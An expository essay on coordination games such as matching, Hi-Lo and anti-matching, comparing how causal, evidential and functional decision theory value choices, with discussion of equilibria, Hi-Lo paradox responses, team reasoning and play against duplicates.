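# Coordination games under causal, evidential and functional decision theory

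## Matching games and three ways to value a choice

In a coordination game, people choose separately and do well only if their choices fit together. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right, and collide otherwise. In a simpler case, two people in separate rooms must each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side, but neither wins anything otherwise. They cannot talk, they have made no plan, and neither cares which side they name. The economist Schelling (1980), in *Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War*, tried this puzzle and several like it on an informal sample of people. They often succeeded, mostly by picking whatever option stood out, which he called a focal point.

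Whether two perfectly rational people should expect to succeed is harder to say, and the answer depends partly on what rational choice is. Decision theory tries to specify which option an agent should take, given what she believes and wants. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good the news would be if she learned she had taken them. Functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, taking into account every place where that procedure runs. Philosophers have mostly compared these theories on puzzles about prisoners and predictors, but matching games test them in a different way.

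### Three payoff tables

Most of the argument uses three small games. In each table, the row is one player's choice and the column is their partner's. The players choose separately, and neither choice causes the other. The first number in a cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the partner's. Payoffs represent everything the players care about. The table is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

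The matching game is the coin puzzle with the prize set at 1:

| | Partner: heads | Partner: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hi-Lo keeps the rule that only a match pays, but makes one match worth twice as much:

| | Partner: High | Partner: Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The anti-matching game pays the players for choosing differently:

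| | Partner: heads | Partner: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tails | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, trace Hi-Lo to Schelling and its name to talks that Bacharach gave in the 1990s, while Sugden credits the game to Hodgson. The anti-matching game differs from the better-known game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The drivers also need to choose differently, but they disagree about who should swerve. Players in the anti-matching game have no such disagreement, because both ways of choosing differently are equally good for each of them.

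A player's best reply is the option with the highest payoff given what her partner does, or what she expects her partner to do. In the matching game, let *p* be her credence (her degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that her partner says heads. Saying heads then has an expected payoff of *p*, and saying tails has an expected payoff of 1 − *p*, so her best reply is heads if *p* is above one half and tails if it is below. In Hi-Lo, where *p* is now her credence that her partner plays High, the expected payoffs are 2*p* for High and 1 − *p* for Low, so High is her best reply whenever *p* exceeds one third.

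A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies each of which is a best reply to the other, so that neither player could gain by changing hers alone. The matching game has two pure equilibria, meaning ones without randomness, in which both players say heads or both say tails. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. If the partner says heads with probability one half, heads and tails give the player the same expected payoff, so she can do no better than toss a coin herself, and the same holds for the partner. No other mixture is an equilibrium. If the partner said heads with probability 0.7, for example, the player's best reply would be to say heads every time, and the partner's best reply to that would be to say heads every time as well. Jost, in *Coordination & Anti-Coordination Games*, counts the same three equilibria for any pure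 coordination game with two options each.

In the mixed equilibrium, the players match half the time, so each expects 0.5, compared with 1 in either pure equilibrium. In Hi-Lo's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses High with probability only one third, because that is the probability at which High and Low give the partner the same expected payoff. Each player then expects two thirds, which is less than they would get if both chose Low.

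Gold and Colman set out an argument, going back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, that a uniquely rational pair of choices must be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose exactly one pair of choices is rational for two players whose rationality is common knowledge. Each player can then work out what the other will do. If the pair were not an equilibrium, at least one player would knowingly pass up a better reply, which a rational player does not do. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that every equilibrium is uniquely rational, so it can't identify which equilibrium to expect when there are several, as there are in each of the three games.

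Hi-Lo has a payoff-dominant equilibrium, High-High, which is better for every player than any other equilibrium. The matching game has none, because its two pure equilibria give the same payoffs. Payoff dominance doesn't remove the difficulty in Hi-Lo, though, because it is a property of the pair of choices and each player controls only one of them. The Hi-Lo paradox is the puzzle of why this should be an obstacle when choosing High is so obvious.

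### The three formulas

All three theories multiply the payoff of each outcome by a weight and add up the results, but they use different weights. Here, *a* is one of the agent's options, H and T mean that the partner says heads or tails, respectively, Cr is the agent's credence, and *u*(*a*, H) is her payoff when she does *a* and the partner says heads.

A causal decision theorist uses her plain credence in each of the partner's choices:

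CDT: value of *a* = Cr(H) × *u*(*a*, H) + Cr(T) × *u*(*a*, T)

The weights are the same whichever option she is assessing, because nothing she does in her room affects what the partner says. The formula is a special case of one that Lewis proposed in 1981, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out his version. In it, the agent divides her credence among hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, then averages the payoffs of each act over those hypotheses, weighted by her credence. In a matching game, "the partner says heads" and "the partner says tails" can serve as the hypotheses.

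An evidential decision theorist lets the weights shift with the option:

EDT: value of *a* = Cr(H given *a*) × *u*(*a*, H) + Cr(T given *a*) × *u*(*a*, T)

Here Cr(H given *a*) is the agent's ordinary conditional credence, which is her credence that the partner says heads *and* she does *a*, divided by her credence that she does *a*. If saying heads would be evidence that the partner says heads too, that evidence affects the value of saying heads. The division is undefined when she is certain that she will not do *a*, so the formula applies only to options she has not ruled out.

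The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the dispute as a disagreement about what it means for states to be independent of acts. Both camps accept that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probability of the states that lead to them, and that those states must be independent of the act. EDT takes this to mean that the act is no evidence about the state, while CDT takes it to mean that the act has no causal influence on the state. The partner's choice is always causally independent of the agent's act, but whether it is also evidentially independent depends on who the partner is.

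FDT changes the thing that the agent imagines varying:

FDT: value of *a* = Cr(H if *F* gives *a*) × *u*(*a*, H) + Cr(T if *F* gives *a*) × *u*(*a*, T)

*F* is the agent's decision procedure, treated as a mathematical function from situations to choices. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the theory under that name in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They explain the "if" with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out the same sum. If the sum had come to something else, both displays would have been different, although no signal passes between them. But if both calculators happened to be pink, supposing one of them green would give no reason to suppose the other green. When an agent who follows FDT imagines choosing differently, she preserves links that come from a shared computation but not coincidental ones.

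MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write all three in one notation, which makes the family resemblance easier to see. It uses Pearl's *do* operator, a device from the study of causation: to *do* something to a variable is to set it by hand, cut it loose from whatever normally determines it, and let the change run on to everything downstream. EDT does no such surgery and simply updates on the act. CDT performs the surgery on the act, and since the partner's choice is not downstream of the act, the credence in that choice stays where it was. FDT performs it one step further back, on the rule that produces the act, and it counts as downstream anything that follows logically from that rule. (MacDermott and colleagues also stress that FDT handles observations differently from the other two. In a single round of a matching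 game the players observe nothing about each other, so that difference has no work to do.)

FDT's formula is harder to apply than the others. Logic determines what a function returns for a given input, so an agent who supposes that *F* returns something else may be supposing something impossible, and there is no agreed way to reason from impossible suppositions. There is also no general method for finding out what depends on *F*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit both points, and describe the lack of a method as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In a matching game, somebody has to decide whether the partner's choice depends on *F*, and how closely, before calculating anything. This is easy with some partners but may not be with an ordinary stranger.

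### When the formulas give the same answer

Take Hi-Lo with a partner who does not deliberate at all. She draws a card from a shuffled pack, plays High if it is a heart, and plays Low otherwise. The agent knows this. Her credence that the partner plays High is one quarter, which gives CDT its numbers:

High: ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = 0.5

Low: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75

EDT uses the agent's credence about her partner's move conditional on her own choice. Her choice is no evidence about a shuffled pack, so that credence is one quarter whether she supposes that she plays High or Low. FDT uses the probability that would hold if the agent's procedure gave a different output. This is also one quarter, because the partner is not running that procedure or anything modelled on it. All three formulas therefore have the same weights and give the same values. All three theories recommend Low here, so EDT and FDT do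 not always favour the jointly best outcome.

The three sums remain identical term by term for any credence in place of the quarter and any payoffs in place of the 2 and the 1, as long as the partner's choice is independent of one's own. Yudkowsky and Soares state a broader condition, that the theories agree whenever the agent's act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. For example, all three give the same advice to a student who knows that studying makes a pass more likely. In a matching game, the act never causes the partner's choice, so any dependence between the choices is non-causal, and the theories may then disagree. But if the agent in Hi-Lo is already confident that her partner will play High, a little dependence will usually leave all three recommending High.

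### The duplicate

Dependence is strongest when the other player is a duplicate, an exact copy of the agent in an exactly similar situation, who therefore makes the same choice. MacDermott and colleagues describe the duplicate as a partner with identical source code. Leslie (1991) imagined a double in another half of the universe, beyond any causal contact, who would have to throw a stone if Leslie threw one. He coined the word "quasi-causing" for this relation between one's own acts and a double's, and thought it as good as real causing for getting things done. A causal decision theorist would reply that one's own choice has no effect on what the double does.

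The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of this disagreement. Two players each cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. When a player faces their own duplicate, CDT recommends defecting, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the duplicate does. EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperating is conclusive evidence that the player will get $1,000,000, while defecting is conclusive evidence that they will get $1,000. FDT also recommends cooperating, because a single procedure determines both choices.

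The theories can disagree even when the agents are not perfect copies. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. If the agent is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does, confessing has an evidential value of −4 and silence one of −2.4, so EDT favours silence. In the million-dollar version, EDT favours cooperation if the probability of matching is even slightly above 0.5005, because the partner's cooperation is worth a million dollars and defecting adds only a thousand. FDT's recommendation depends on why the agents' choices are alike. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that an agent who follows FDT can take into account a decision function that is merely similar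 to hers, and that she stops cooperating with a partner who does not share hers, such as a follower of CDT.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the agent's position here is the same as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already put a million in a box or left it empty, depending on what she expected the agent to do. Philosophers have argued over that case for more than fifty years. Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists reject evidential reasoning, but that doesn't settle the question.

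### What is different about matching

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. CDT's formula uses the agent's credence in each of her partner's choices, but in this game any credences give the same verdict. In the matching game, no option dominates. Heads is better if the partner chooses heads, and tails is better if the partner chooses tails. The same is true of High and Low, so CDT's verdict in these games depends on the agent's credences about her partner's choice.

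The players' interests also coincide exactly. Each cell of the three tables holds the same number twice, so players have no temptation to exploit each other that a promise or a sense of fairness would need to restrain. Gold and Colman illustrate this by supposing that each player cares about the other and values a weighted average of both payoffs. In a matching game, that average equals the original payoff whatever the weights. In the prisoner's dilemma above, by contrast, weighing the two payoffs equally makes a mismatch worth $500,500 to each player, and cooperating becomes the better option whatever the partner does. Goodwill can therefore resolve the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help two people in separate rooms name the same side of a coin.

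For players with no connection between them, the anti-matching game is equivalent to the matching game, because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one game's table into the other's. But two duplicates will always win the matching game and can never win the anti-matching game. Dependence between choices therefore matters in these games too, but here it affects whether the players succeed together, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it affected whether to pass up a sure gain.

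Under CDT, the agent's choice depends on her credence about what her partner will say, which the payoff table does not contain. If the partner is also a causal decision theorist, she needs a credence about what the agent will say.

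## Causal decision theory and the choice of a best reply

In Hi-Lo, a causal decision theorist plays High if *p*, her credence that her partner plays High, is above one third, because 2*p* is then more than 1 − *p*. She plays Low if *p* is below one third. At exactly one third, both options are worth two thirds and she may take either. More generally, if the better match pays *b*, the worse match pays *w* and a mismatch pays nothing, the threshold is *w*/(*b* + *w*). This is about 0.01 for prizes of 100 and 1, and about 0.48 for prizes of 11 and 10. Because *b* is larger than *w*, the threshold is always below one half, so she always needs less confidence in her partner to play High than to play Low.

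When the partner drew a card, the agent could base her credence on the shuffled pack. Suppose instead that the partner is also a causal decision theorist, and that the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge. Let *q* be the partner's credence that the agent plays High. The agent can infer that her partner will play High if *q* is above one third, so *p* should equal her credence that *q* is above one third. But the partner can reason in the same way, so *q* should equal the partner's credence that *p* is above one third. Each step replaces a question about what a player will do with a question about what a player believes, and no step determines the value of *p* or *q*.

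An agent can justify playing Low with an unending series of beliefs. She plays Low because she is confident that her partner will. She is confident of that because she thinks her partner expects her to play Low, and expects it for the same kind of reason, and so on. If her partner's beliefs mirror hers, both play Low, all these beliefs are true, and each act is a best reply to the other.

Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, describes the models that game theorists use to make such claims exact. A model lists possible plays of the game, what each player chooses in each play, and which plays she cannot tell apart. A player knows whatever is true in every play she considers possible. The smallest model for Hi-Lo with Low as the outcome contains a single play, in which both players choose Low. Each knows that the other chooses Low, so each maximizes her expected payoff. Each also knows this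 about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on, so their rationality is common knowledge. Yet they get 1 each instead of 2. Since the model is consistent, no argument from common knowledge of rationality alone can rule Low out.

Common knowledge of rationality can rule out options in other games. Roy cites Brandenburger and Dekel's result that players who are rational, and who commonly believe each other to be rational, never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the partner does. This leaves only defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but it eliminates nothing in Hi-Lo, because Low is the better choice against a partner who plays Low.

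### The Hi-Lo paradox

Most people find this conclusion hard to believe. Gold and Colman report that almost all players in experiments choose High, and that the choice also seems rational to people. If it is rational, either the standard account of rationality leaves something out or the players know more about each other than it assumes.

Sugden writes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Hodgson was the first to notice the problem, in 1967, while arguing about utilitarianism. Under act-utilitarianism, each person should do whatever has the best consequences; under rule-utilitarianism, each should follow the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. Many philosophers then thought that the second theory was a special case of the first, and Hodgson used the game to show that it was not. His players are good utilitarians whose payoffs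 measure the overall good, so selfishness cannot explain their difficulty. Both should play High under rule-utilitarianism, but under act-utilitarianism neither can work out what to do until he knows what the other will do.

Sugden illustrates the point with two footballers. One must pass to the other, each must choose left or right, and there is no time to call out. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. The first player objects that right is a good move for him only if his teammate goes right, and that the coach has given his teammate no more reason to do so than he has given him. The coach has told them what they should do together, but the player wants to know what *he* should do, given what he expects of his teammate. On the threshold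 formula, he should go right if his credence that his teammate goes right is above 10/21, and the coach has not shown that it is.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gave the problem its most careful early treatment. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, the outcome is worth 10 units; if neither pushes, it is worth 6; and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. If both push, each has done the best he could given what the other did, but the same is true if neither pushes. Both agents can therefore satisfy act-utilitarianism and still produce 6 units when they could have produced 10. Regan called act-utilitarianism "indeterminate" for this reason.

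Regan was asking which act is in fact best, whatever the agents believe. Under CDT, the best act is the one with the highest expected value, so what Whiff should do also depends on his credence that Poof will push. He should push if it is above 6/16. But the indeterminacy remains. If both agents have a credence of 0.2, neither pushes, both are following CDT correctly, and each agent's credence would have been more accurate if it were even lower.

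Regan then considered several attempts to show that the theory does require both agents to push. One is that this is obvious. Mackie had argued that rational and well-meaning agents who know this about each other will reach the best outcome as if they had planned it together. Regan agreed that what they should do is in some sense obvious, but replied that the act-utilitarian principle doesn't make it so. Another argument, from symmetry, is that the theory must require the same act of Whiff and Poof because their positions are identical, and that pushing is the better act for both to do. Regan answered with a game in which the world is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. The positions are again identical, so by the symmetry argument both agents should push. But when both push, each could have done better by not pushing, so neither satisfies act-utilitarianism.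 Because act-utilitarianism evaluates each person's act separately, it doesn't require people in identical positions to act alike.

Others supplied the missing recommendation by adding a separate principle. Harsanyi and Selten proposed that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists, and Sugden attributes a similar "Principle of Coordination" to Gauthier. The principle is consistent with CDT, because a player who expects her partner to follow it does best to follow it herself. Gauthier thought it completed act-utilitarianism in the spirit of that theory. Sugden replies that the principle tells the players jointly how to act, whereas an act-utilitarian considers only the consequences of his own act. The act-utilitarian can expect his partner to follow the principle only if rationality requires doing so, and whether it does is the point in dispute. Gold and Colman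 also object that the principle gives no insight into the behaviour it is meant to explain, and note that Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a temporary workaround.

Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, took the failure as a reason to revise the definition of rational choice. He objected, as Roy reports, that the standard arguments "fail to exclude" the worse match: they don't recommend Low, but they can't rule it out. He sorted the existing explanations by what they change. Some change the game, for instance by letting the players send signals first or play repeatedly. Others give the players some limited or faulty way of reasoning, such as the Stackelberg heuristic, on which each player chooses as though her partner could read her mind. Neither kind satisfied him, because choosing High seems right in the original game and doesn't seem to involve a mistake.

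### Is ignorance a credence of one half?

One might try a simpler answer before revising anything. The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another, so an agent who has no idea what her partner will do could treat High and Low as equally likely. With *p* at one half, High is worth 1 and Low is worth 0.5, so she plays High. If her partner reasons in the same way, they get 2 each. The threshold is below one half in every Hi-Lo game, so this answer always selects the better match.

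Gold and Colman call the argument fallacious. They say the principle might suit a choice that depends on the weather, but the partner is a reasoner who forms expectations about the agent. If the argument were valid, the partner would know it, predict that the agent will play High, and therefore play High with certainty. This contradicts the argument's assumption that the partner is equally likely to play either option.

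The agent could reply that the credence of one half was only a starting point. Once she sees where the argument leads, she raises her credence in High from one half to 1, which makes High look even better, so her conclusion still holds without the original premise. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it exposes a different weakness. If she had started from one quarter, Low would have been her best reply. Her partner, starting from the same figure, would have played Low too, and on realizing this she would have lowered her credence in High to zero, which favours Low more strongly. Both lines of reasoning end in beliefs that fit the acts. The only reason to start from one half rather than one quarter is the agent's supposed lack of evidence, but she does have some. She knows that her partner is rational and faces the same problem, although this doesn't determine which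 number she should use.

Ignorance also does not always lead to a credence of one half. The agent might instead apply the principle to her partner's beliefs and treat every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Her partner plays High when *q* is above one third, which then has probability two thirds, so the agent's credence in High is two thirds. Both versions of the principle favour High, but they give different credences, and with different payoffs they could support different acts.

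Regan had another objection, which is that indifference succeeds in Hi-Lo only because of the particular payoffs. In his second version of the button case, the world is still worth 10 if both push and 6 if neither does, but it is now worth 5 if Whiff pushes alone and 0 if Poof pushes alone. Each agent treats the other as equally likely to push or not:

| | Value of pushing | Value of not pushing |
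|---|---|---|
| Whiff | ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 |
| Poof | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 6 = 5.5 |

Whiff pushes and Poof does not. They produce 5 units, less than if both had pushed or neither had, although both care only about the total and both followed the principle. Assuming equal probabilities may still be sensible for someone who knows nothing about her partner's reasoning, but it is much harder to defend when each player can reproduce the other's argument.

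### Weirich's intention to play High

In *Initiating Coordination*, Weirich (2007) tried to resolve the paradox without a principle of indifference and without changing who does the reasoning. He holds that individual rationality leads both players to choose High if it governs their intentions as well as their acts.

Weirich begins with agents who cannot solve the problem. Following Sobel, he calls an agent hyperrational if she acts only to maximize utility. Habit, convention and salience don't affect her unless they change the utilities of her options. In Hi-Lo, she plays High only if her partner does, and her partner, who is also hyperrational, plays High only if she does. She can't solve this by committing herself to High. Suppose someone offered her a pill that would make her play High. Taking it might have excellent results, but any commitment to High raises the probability that she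 plays High, and by definition she raises that probability only if High already maximizes utility. He calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

In Weirich's view, a fully rational agent has more freedom. She can form an intention, a kind of commitment that she controls directly. Forming an intention is an act with its own consequences, so she can evaluate it separately from the act she intends. His simplest example is an agent who is indifferent between two options, like the donkey in the old story that stands between two piles of hay. Forming an intention to take one option ends her hesitation and also gives her a reason to take it, because doing so now fulfils an intention.

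Good consequences are not sufficient to make an intention rational, however. Weirich recalls Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which an agent would benefit from intending to drink a toxin but has no good reason to drink it when the time comes. Weirich concludes that an intention needs both good effects and support from reasons for the intended act. His solution to Hi-Lo therefore has to show that an intention to play High meets both requirements:

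1. One player forms the intention to play High.
2. The other player foresees this intention. She now expects High, so playing High maximizes her own utility.
3. The first player knows that the intention has this effect on her partner, so she expects her partner to play High.
4. Given that expectation, playing High maximizes the first player's utility too. The intention therefore has the support it needed, and she has no reason to abandon it.

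Weirich compares the intention to the belief of a contestant who knows that if she is confident she will win, she will perform well enough to win. She may adopt the belief for its benefits, but once she has it, she also has evidence that it is true.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, since the players cannot communicate during the game. Weirich suggests that a player might announce her intention beforehand, or that her partner might predict it from her character or her full rationality. It might even be common knowledge that at least one player is an "instigator" of coordination. He acknowledges that he assumes this knowledge without explaining how the players came by it.

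For a causal decision theorist, the source of foresight matters a great deal. An announcement causes the partner's belief. Announcing High has consequences worth 2 and announcing Low has consequences worth 1, so under CDT the agent should announce High. (Regan doubted that even an agreement would help his agents, because each satisfies act-utilitarianism if both break the agreement. But he was again concerned with what is in fact best, and in CDT an agreement helps if it brings *p* above one third.) Where the partner relies on the agent's character, the partner's belief already exists and the agent's new intention does not cause it. If the partner is already confident that the agent will play High, and the agent knows this, her credence is above the threshold and she would choose High without any special argument about intentions.

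Predicting the intention from the agent's full rationality is more ambitious, because it would need no facts about this particular agent. But this works only if full rationality leads to an intention to play High rather than Low. If the partner foresaw an intention to play Low, that intention would support itself in the same four steps. The better results of intending to play High favour that intention once the agent can take her partner's foresight for granted. Weirich's argument therefore shows how two rational individuals can reach High without a mistake in reasoning. It doesn't show that they must, unless they begin with knowledge beyond common knowledge of payoffs and rationality.

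Roy develops a related account that makes a further condition explicit. In Hi-Lo, each player may intend that they both reach High-High, but neither can carry out this intention alone. Following Bratman and Velleman, Roy holds that a person should form such an intention only if she knows that the other would form it too on learning of hers. Two players with the same intention must still act on it, so Roy adds to his models what each player knows about the other's intentions.

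### Reasoning as a team

Bacharach, Sugden, and Gold and Colman think the trouble is that each player reasons as an individual, asking what she should do given her expectations of her partner. A team reasoner asks what *we* should do. She looks for the pair of choices that would be best for both players taken together and, if there is exactly one, does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best pair is High-High, so she plays High. She doesn't need a prior estimate of *p* to identify that pair.

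Gold and Colman stress that team reasoning changes who counts as the agent, since merely caring about one's partner leaves the Hi-Lo table unchanged. But if the pair is a single agent choosing among the four possible outcomes, Hi-Lo becomes an easy decision with one best option. Individual reasoning is then the special case in which the team has one member.

Regan had reached a similar idea in ethics. Under his "co-operative utilitarianism", each agent should first identify who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. She needs to identify the others first because a player who does her part alone gets nothing. Bacharach addressed the same risk in a theory that Gold and Colman call unreliable team interaction, in which a player may be unsure whether her partner reasons as a team member.

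Suppose that each player independently reasons as a team member with probability *t* and otherwise plays Low. If team members play High, both players choose High with probability *t*² and both choose Low with probability (1 − *t*)², so each player's average payoff is 2*t*² + (1 − *t*)². If team members play Low, everyone plays Low and gets 1. Playing High is therefore better for the team only if *t* is above two thirds. A team with unreliable members may reasonably choose Low, although the assumption that everyone outside the team plays Low is deliberately pessimistic.

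Weirich objects that team reasoning permits an agent to act against her own preferences, even when those preferences are fully rational and take everything into account. Bacharach answered that someone who adopts the team's point of view sees her decision only in terms of the team's goals, and so does not see herself as acting against her preferences. Weirich replies that a person can be aware of both her own goals and the team's, and can notice when they conflict. He adds that even if she does lose sight of her own preferences, this hardly makes it rational to act against them.

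The objection is strongest in the prisoner's dilemma, where a team reasoner may cooperate although defecting would give her a higher payoff whatever her partner did. It is weaker in Hi-Lo because the team and its members rank the outcomes identically. Playing High there goes against a player's own preferences only if she is more than two thirds confident that her partner will play Low. When both players are known to reason as a team, *p* is 1, a credence that individual reasoning could not establish, and CDT also recommends High.

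A theory of team reasoning must also explain why a rational individual should begin to reason this way. According to Weirich, Bacharach held that rationality permits team reasoning but does not require it, and he looked to social psychology for the features of a situation that lead people to identify with a group. Gold and Colman think that trying to prove group identification rational raises large and "probably insuperable" problems, and they see more promise in basing it on morality. If they are right, two perfectly rational players may still not reason as a team, and for them the Hi-Lo paradox remains. Weirich suggests that commitment to a team might instead change what each member wants. If a player gained more than 1 extra from playing High, whatever her partner did, High would always be her best option, but the changed payoffs would make it a different game.

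### Playing against a duplicate

Regan also considered another argument Whiff might make: "If I push, then pushing is the right act for Poof. Poof does what is right, so he will push. If I don't push, he won't either. So I should push and get the 10 units." Regan replied that this assumes not only that Poof does act rightly, but that he *would* do so whatever Whiff did, which seems to make Whiff's choice determine Poof's. If Poof can assume the same about Whiff, each choice determines the other, and nothing in the description of two separate agents supports this.

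With a duplicate, the link between the choices is part of the description, so the agent knows that both will play High or both will play Low. CDT still doesn't let her use this link as Whiff wanted. Her act has no effect on the duplicate, so the formula uses the same credence that the duplicate plays High when evaluating either of her options.

But the duplicate, unlike an ordinary partner, gives the agent a way to arrive at *p*. Since she is certain that they choose alike, her credence that the duplicate will play High must equal her credence that she herself will. If she thinks it 30 per cent likely that she will choose High, *p* is 0.3, High is worth 0.6 and Low is worth 0.7, so CDT recommends Low. If she thinks it 40 per cent likely, High is worth 0.8 and Low is worth 0.6, so CDT recommends High.

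Philosophers disagree about whether someone can have such credences while she is still deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent has no degree of belief about an act she is still deciding on. Joyce replied that she may have one, although CDT doesn't need it to evaluate her options. That is true in most problems, but here the agent's credence about her own act is the obvious source for her credence about the duplicate. If Levi is right, she loses that source and is in the same position as she was with a stranger.

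If Joyce is right, the agent learns something from her first calculation. When she finds that Low has the higher expected payoff, she should become more confident that she will choose Low, and so that her duplicate will too. Because her credences have changed, she needs to calculate again. Skyrms and Eells studied this kind of deliberation, in which the agent repeatedly revises the probabilities of her own acts in light of their expected payoffs until those probabilities settle.

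For illustration, let the agent move her credence a quarter of the way towards certainty in whichever option currently looks better:

| Step | Credence in High, starting at 0.30 | Value of High and Low | Credence in High, starting at 0.40 | Value of High and Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.45 and 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.10 and 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.34 and 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.33 and 0.34 |

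The first deliberation moves towards certainty in Low and the second towards certainty in High. A different speed of adjustment would change the numbers in the table but not where each deliberation ends, as long as the agent always moves towards the better option without overshooting. One third is also a resting point, because both options are then worth the same, but the smallest disturbance moves the agent away from it. An agent who begins below one third settles on Low and one who begins above it settles on High, but CDT does not specify where to begin.

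Skyrms's Nice Demon raises the same difficulty with a predictor in place of a duplicate. A benevolent demon predicts which of two options the agent will take and puts a prize on that option. As she becomes more confident that she will take an option, she becomes more confident that the demon has favoured it, so it looks better to her. If the demon places a prize of 2 on High when he predicts High and a prize of 1 on Low when he predicts Low, her payoffs are those of Hi-Lo, with his prediction in place of the partner's choice. If he also gains whatever she gains, the game is Hi-Lo with the demon as the other player.

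Suppose the likeness is imperfect, so that the demon is right with probability *r* whichever option the agent takes. If she is certain that she will choose Low, her credence that he has predicted High is 1 − *r*. She is content with Low only if this is below one third, so *r* must be above two thirds. With a demon who is right 90 per cent of the time, she can settle on Low if she starts with a credence below about 0.29 that she will choose High. With one who is right 60 per cent of the time, she always thinks it at least 40 per cent likely that he has predicted High, so CDT leads her to High whatever her starting credence. CDT can therefore lead her to the worse match when the predictor is perfect, but not when the predictor is poor or her partner only loosely resembles her.

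Decision theorists call an option self-ratifying if it has the highest expected payoff on the supposition that the agent takes it. High and Low are both self-ratifying when the agent plays with a duplicate, or with a demon who is right more than two thirds of the time. A duplicate makes the same choice as the agent, so if she plays High, Low would have brought her 0 instead of 2, and if she plays Low, High would have brought her 0 instead of 1. A decision is unstable if, instead, each choice is evidence that the other would have been better, as in the cases that Richter used against CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice among several self-ratifying options as an open problem.

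Gallow and Barnett propose measuring how ratifiable an option is by how far it beats the alternative, supposing that the agent takes it. High beats Low by 2 if she takes High, and Low beats High by 1 if she takes Low, so on their proposal she should prefer High whatever her starting point. The proposal is controversial, and it adds a principle to CDT that the formula for expected payoff does not contain. Spencer objects that in some problems it forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than the others, given the information that taking it provides.

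Even without such a principle, two duplicates who follow CDT will always match if their deliberation is deterministic. They start with the same credences, make the same calculations and break any tie in the same way. Even if each mistakes the other for a stranger, they have the same beliefs about that stranger and so make the same choice. They could choose differently only if they used separate random devices. For example, if each settled on a probability of one third for the same option and drew lots accordingly, they would mismatch four times in nine.

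In the plain matching game, deterministic duplicates who follow CDT lose nothing, since both saying heads is as good as both saying tails. In Hi-Lo, they may both play Low and get 1 each when they could have got 2. Each can regret the expectations she started with, but by CDT's standard she can't regret her choice, because playing High against a duplicate who plays Low would have got her nothing.

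An agent who knows in advance that she will be copied can influence what she and her duplicate will expect of each other. If she acquires a disposition to play High before the copying, she causes her duplicate to have it too. When they play, each expects the other to play High and so does best to play High. Causal decision theorists often say that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition before a problem arises even when acting on it will be irrational, as with taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. In the coordination game, acting on the disposition is rational too. After the copying, however, she can no longer affect her duplicate's disposition. If she is then confident that they will both play Low, under CDT she should play Low.

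## Evidential decision theory and choices as evidence about the partner

An evidential decision theorist who plays Hi-Lo with her duplicate evaluates each option by what she should expect the duplicate to do if she chooses it. The duplicate is certain to make the same choice she does, so High is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. EDT therefore recommends High however likely she initially thought either of them was to play it, while under CDT that initial credence could lead both copies to play Low.

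With a less similar partner she needs two numbers. Let *h* be her credence that they will match if she plays High, and *k* her credence that they will match if she plays Low. A mismatch pays nothing, so EDT's formula reduces to:

High: 2*h*

Low: *k*

She should play High if twice the probability of a match given High, *h*, exceeds the probability of a match given Low, *k*. With a duplicate, *h* and *k* are both 1. With an independent partner, *h* is *p* and *k* is 1 − *p*, which gives CDT's threshold of one third.

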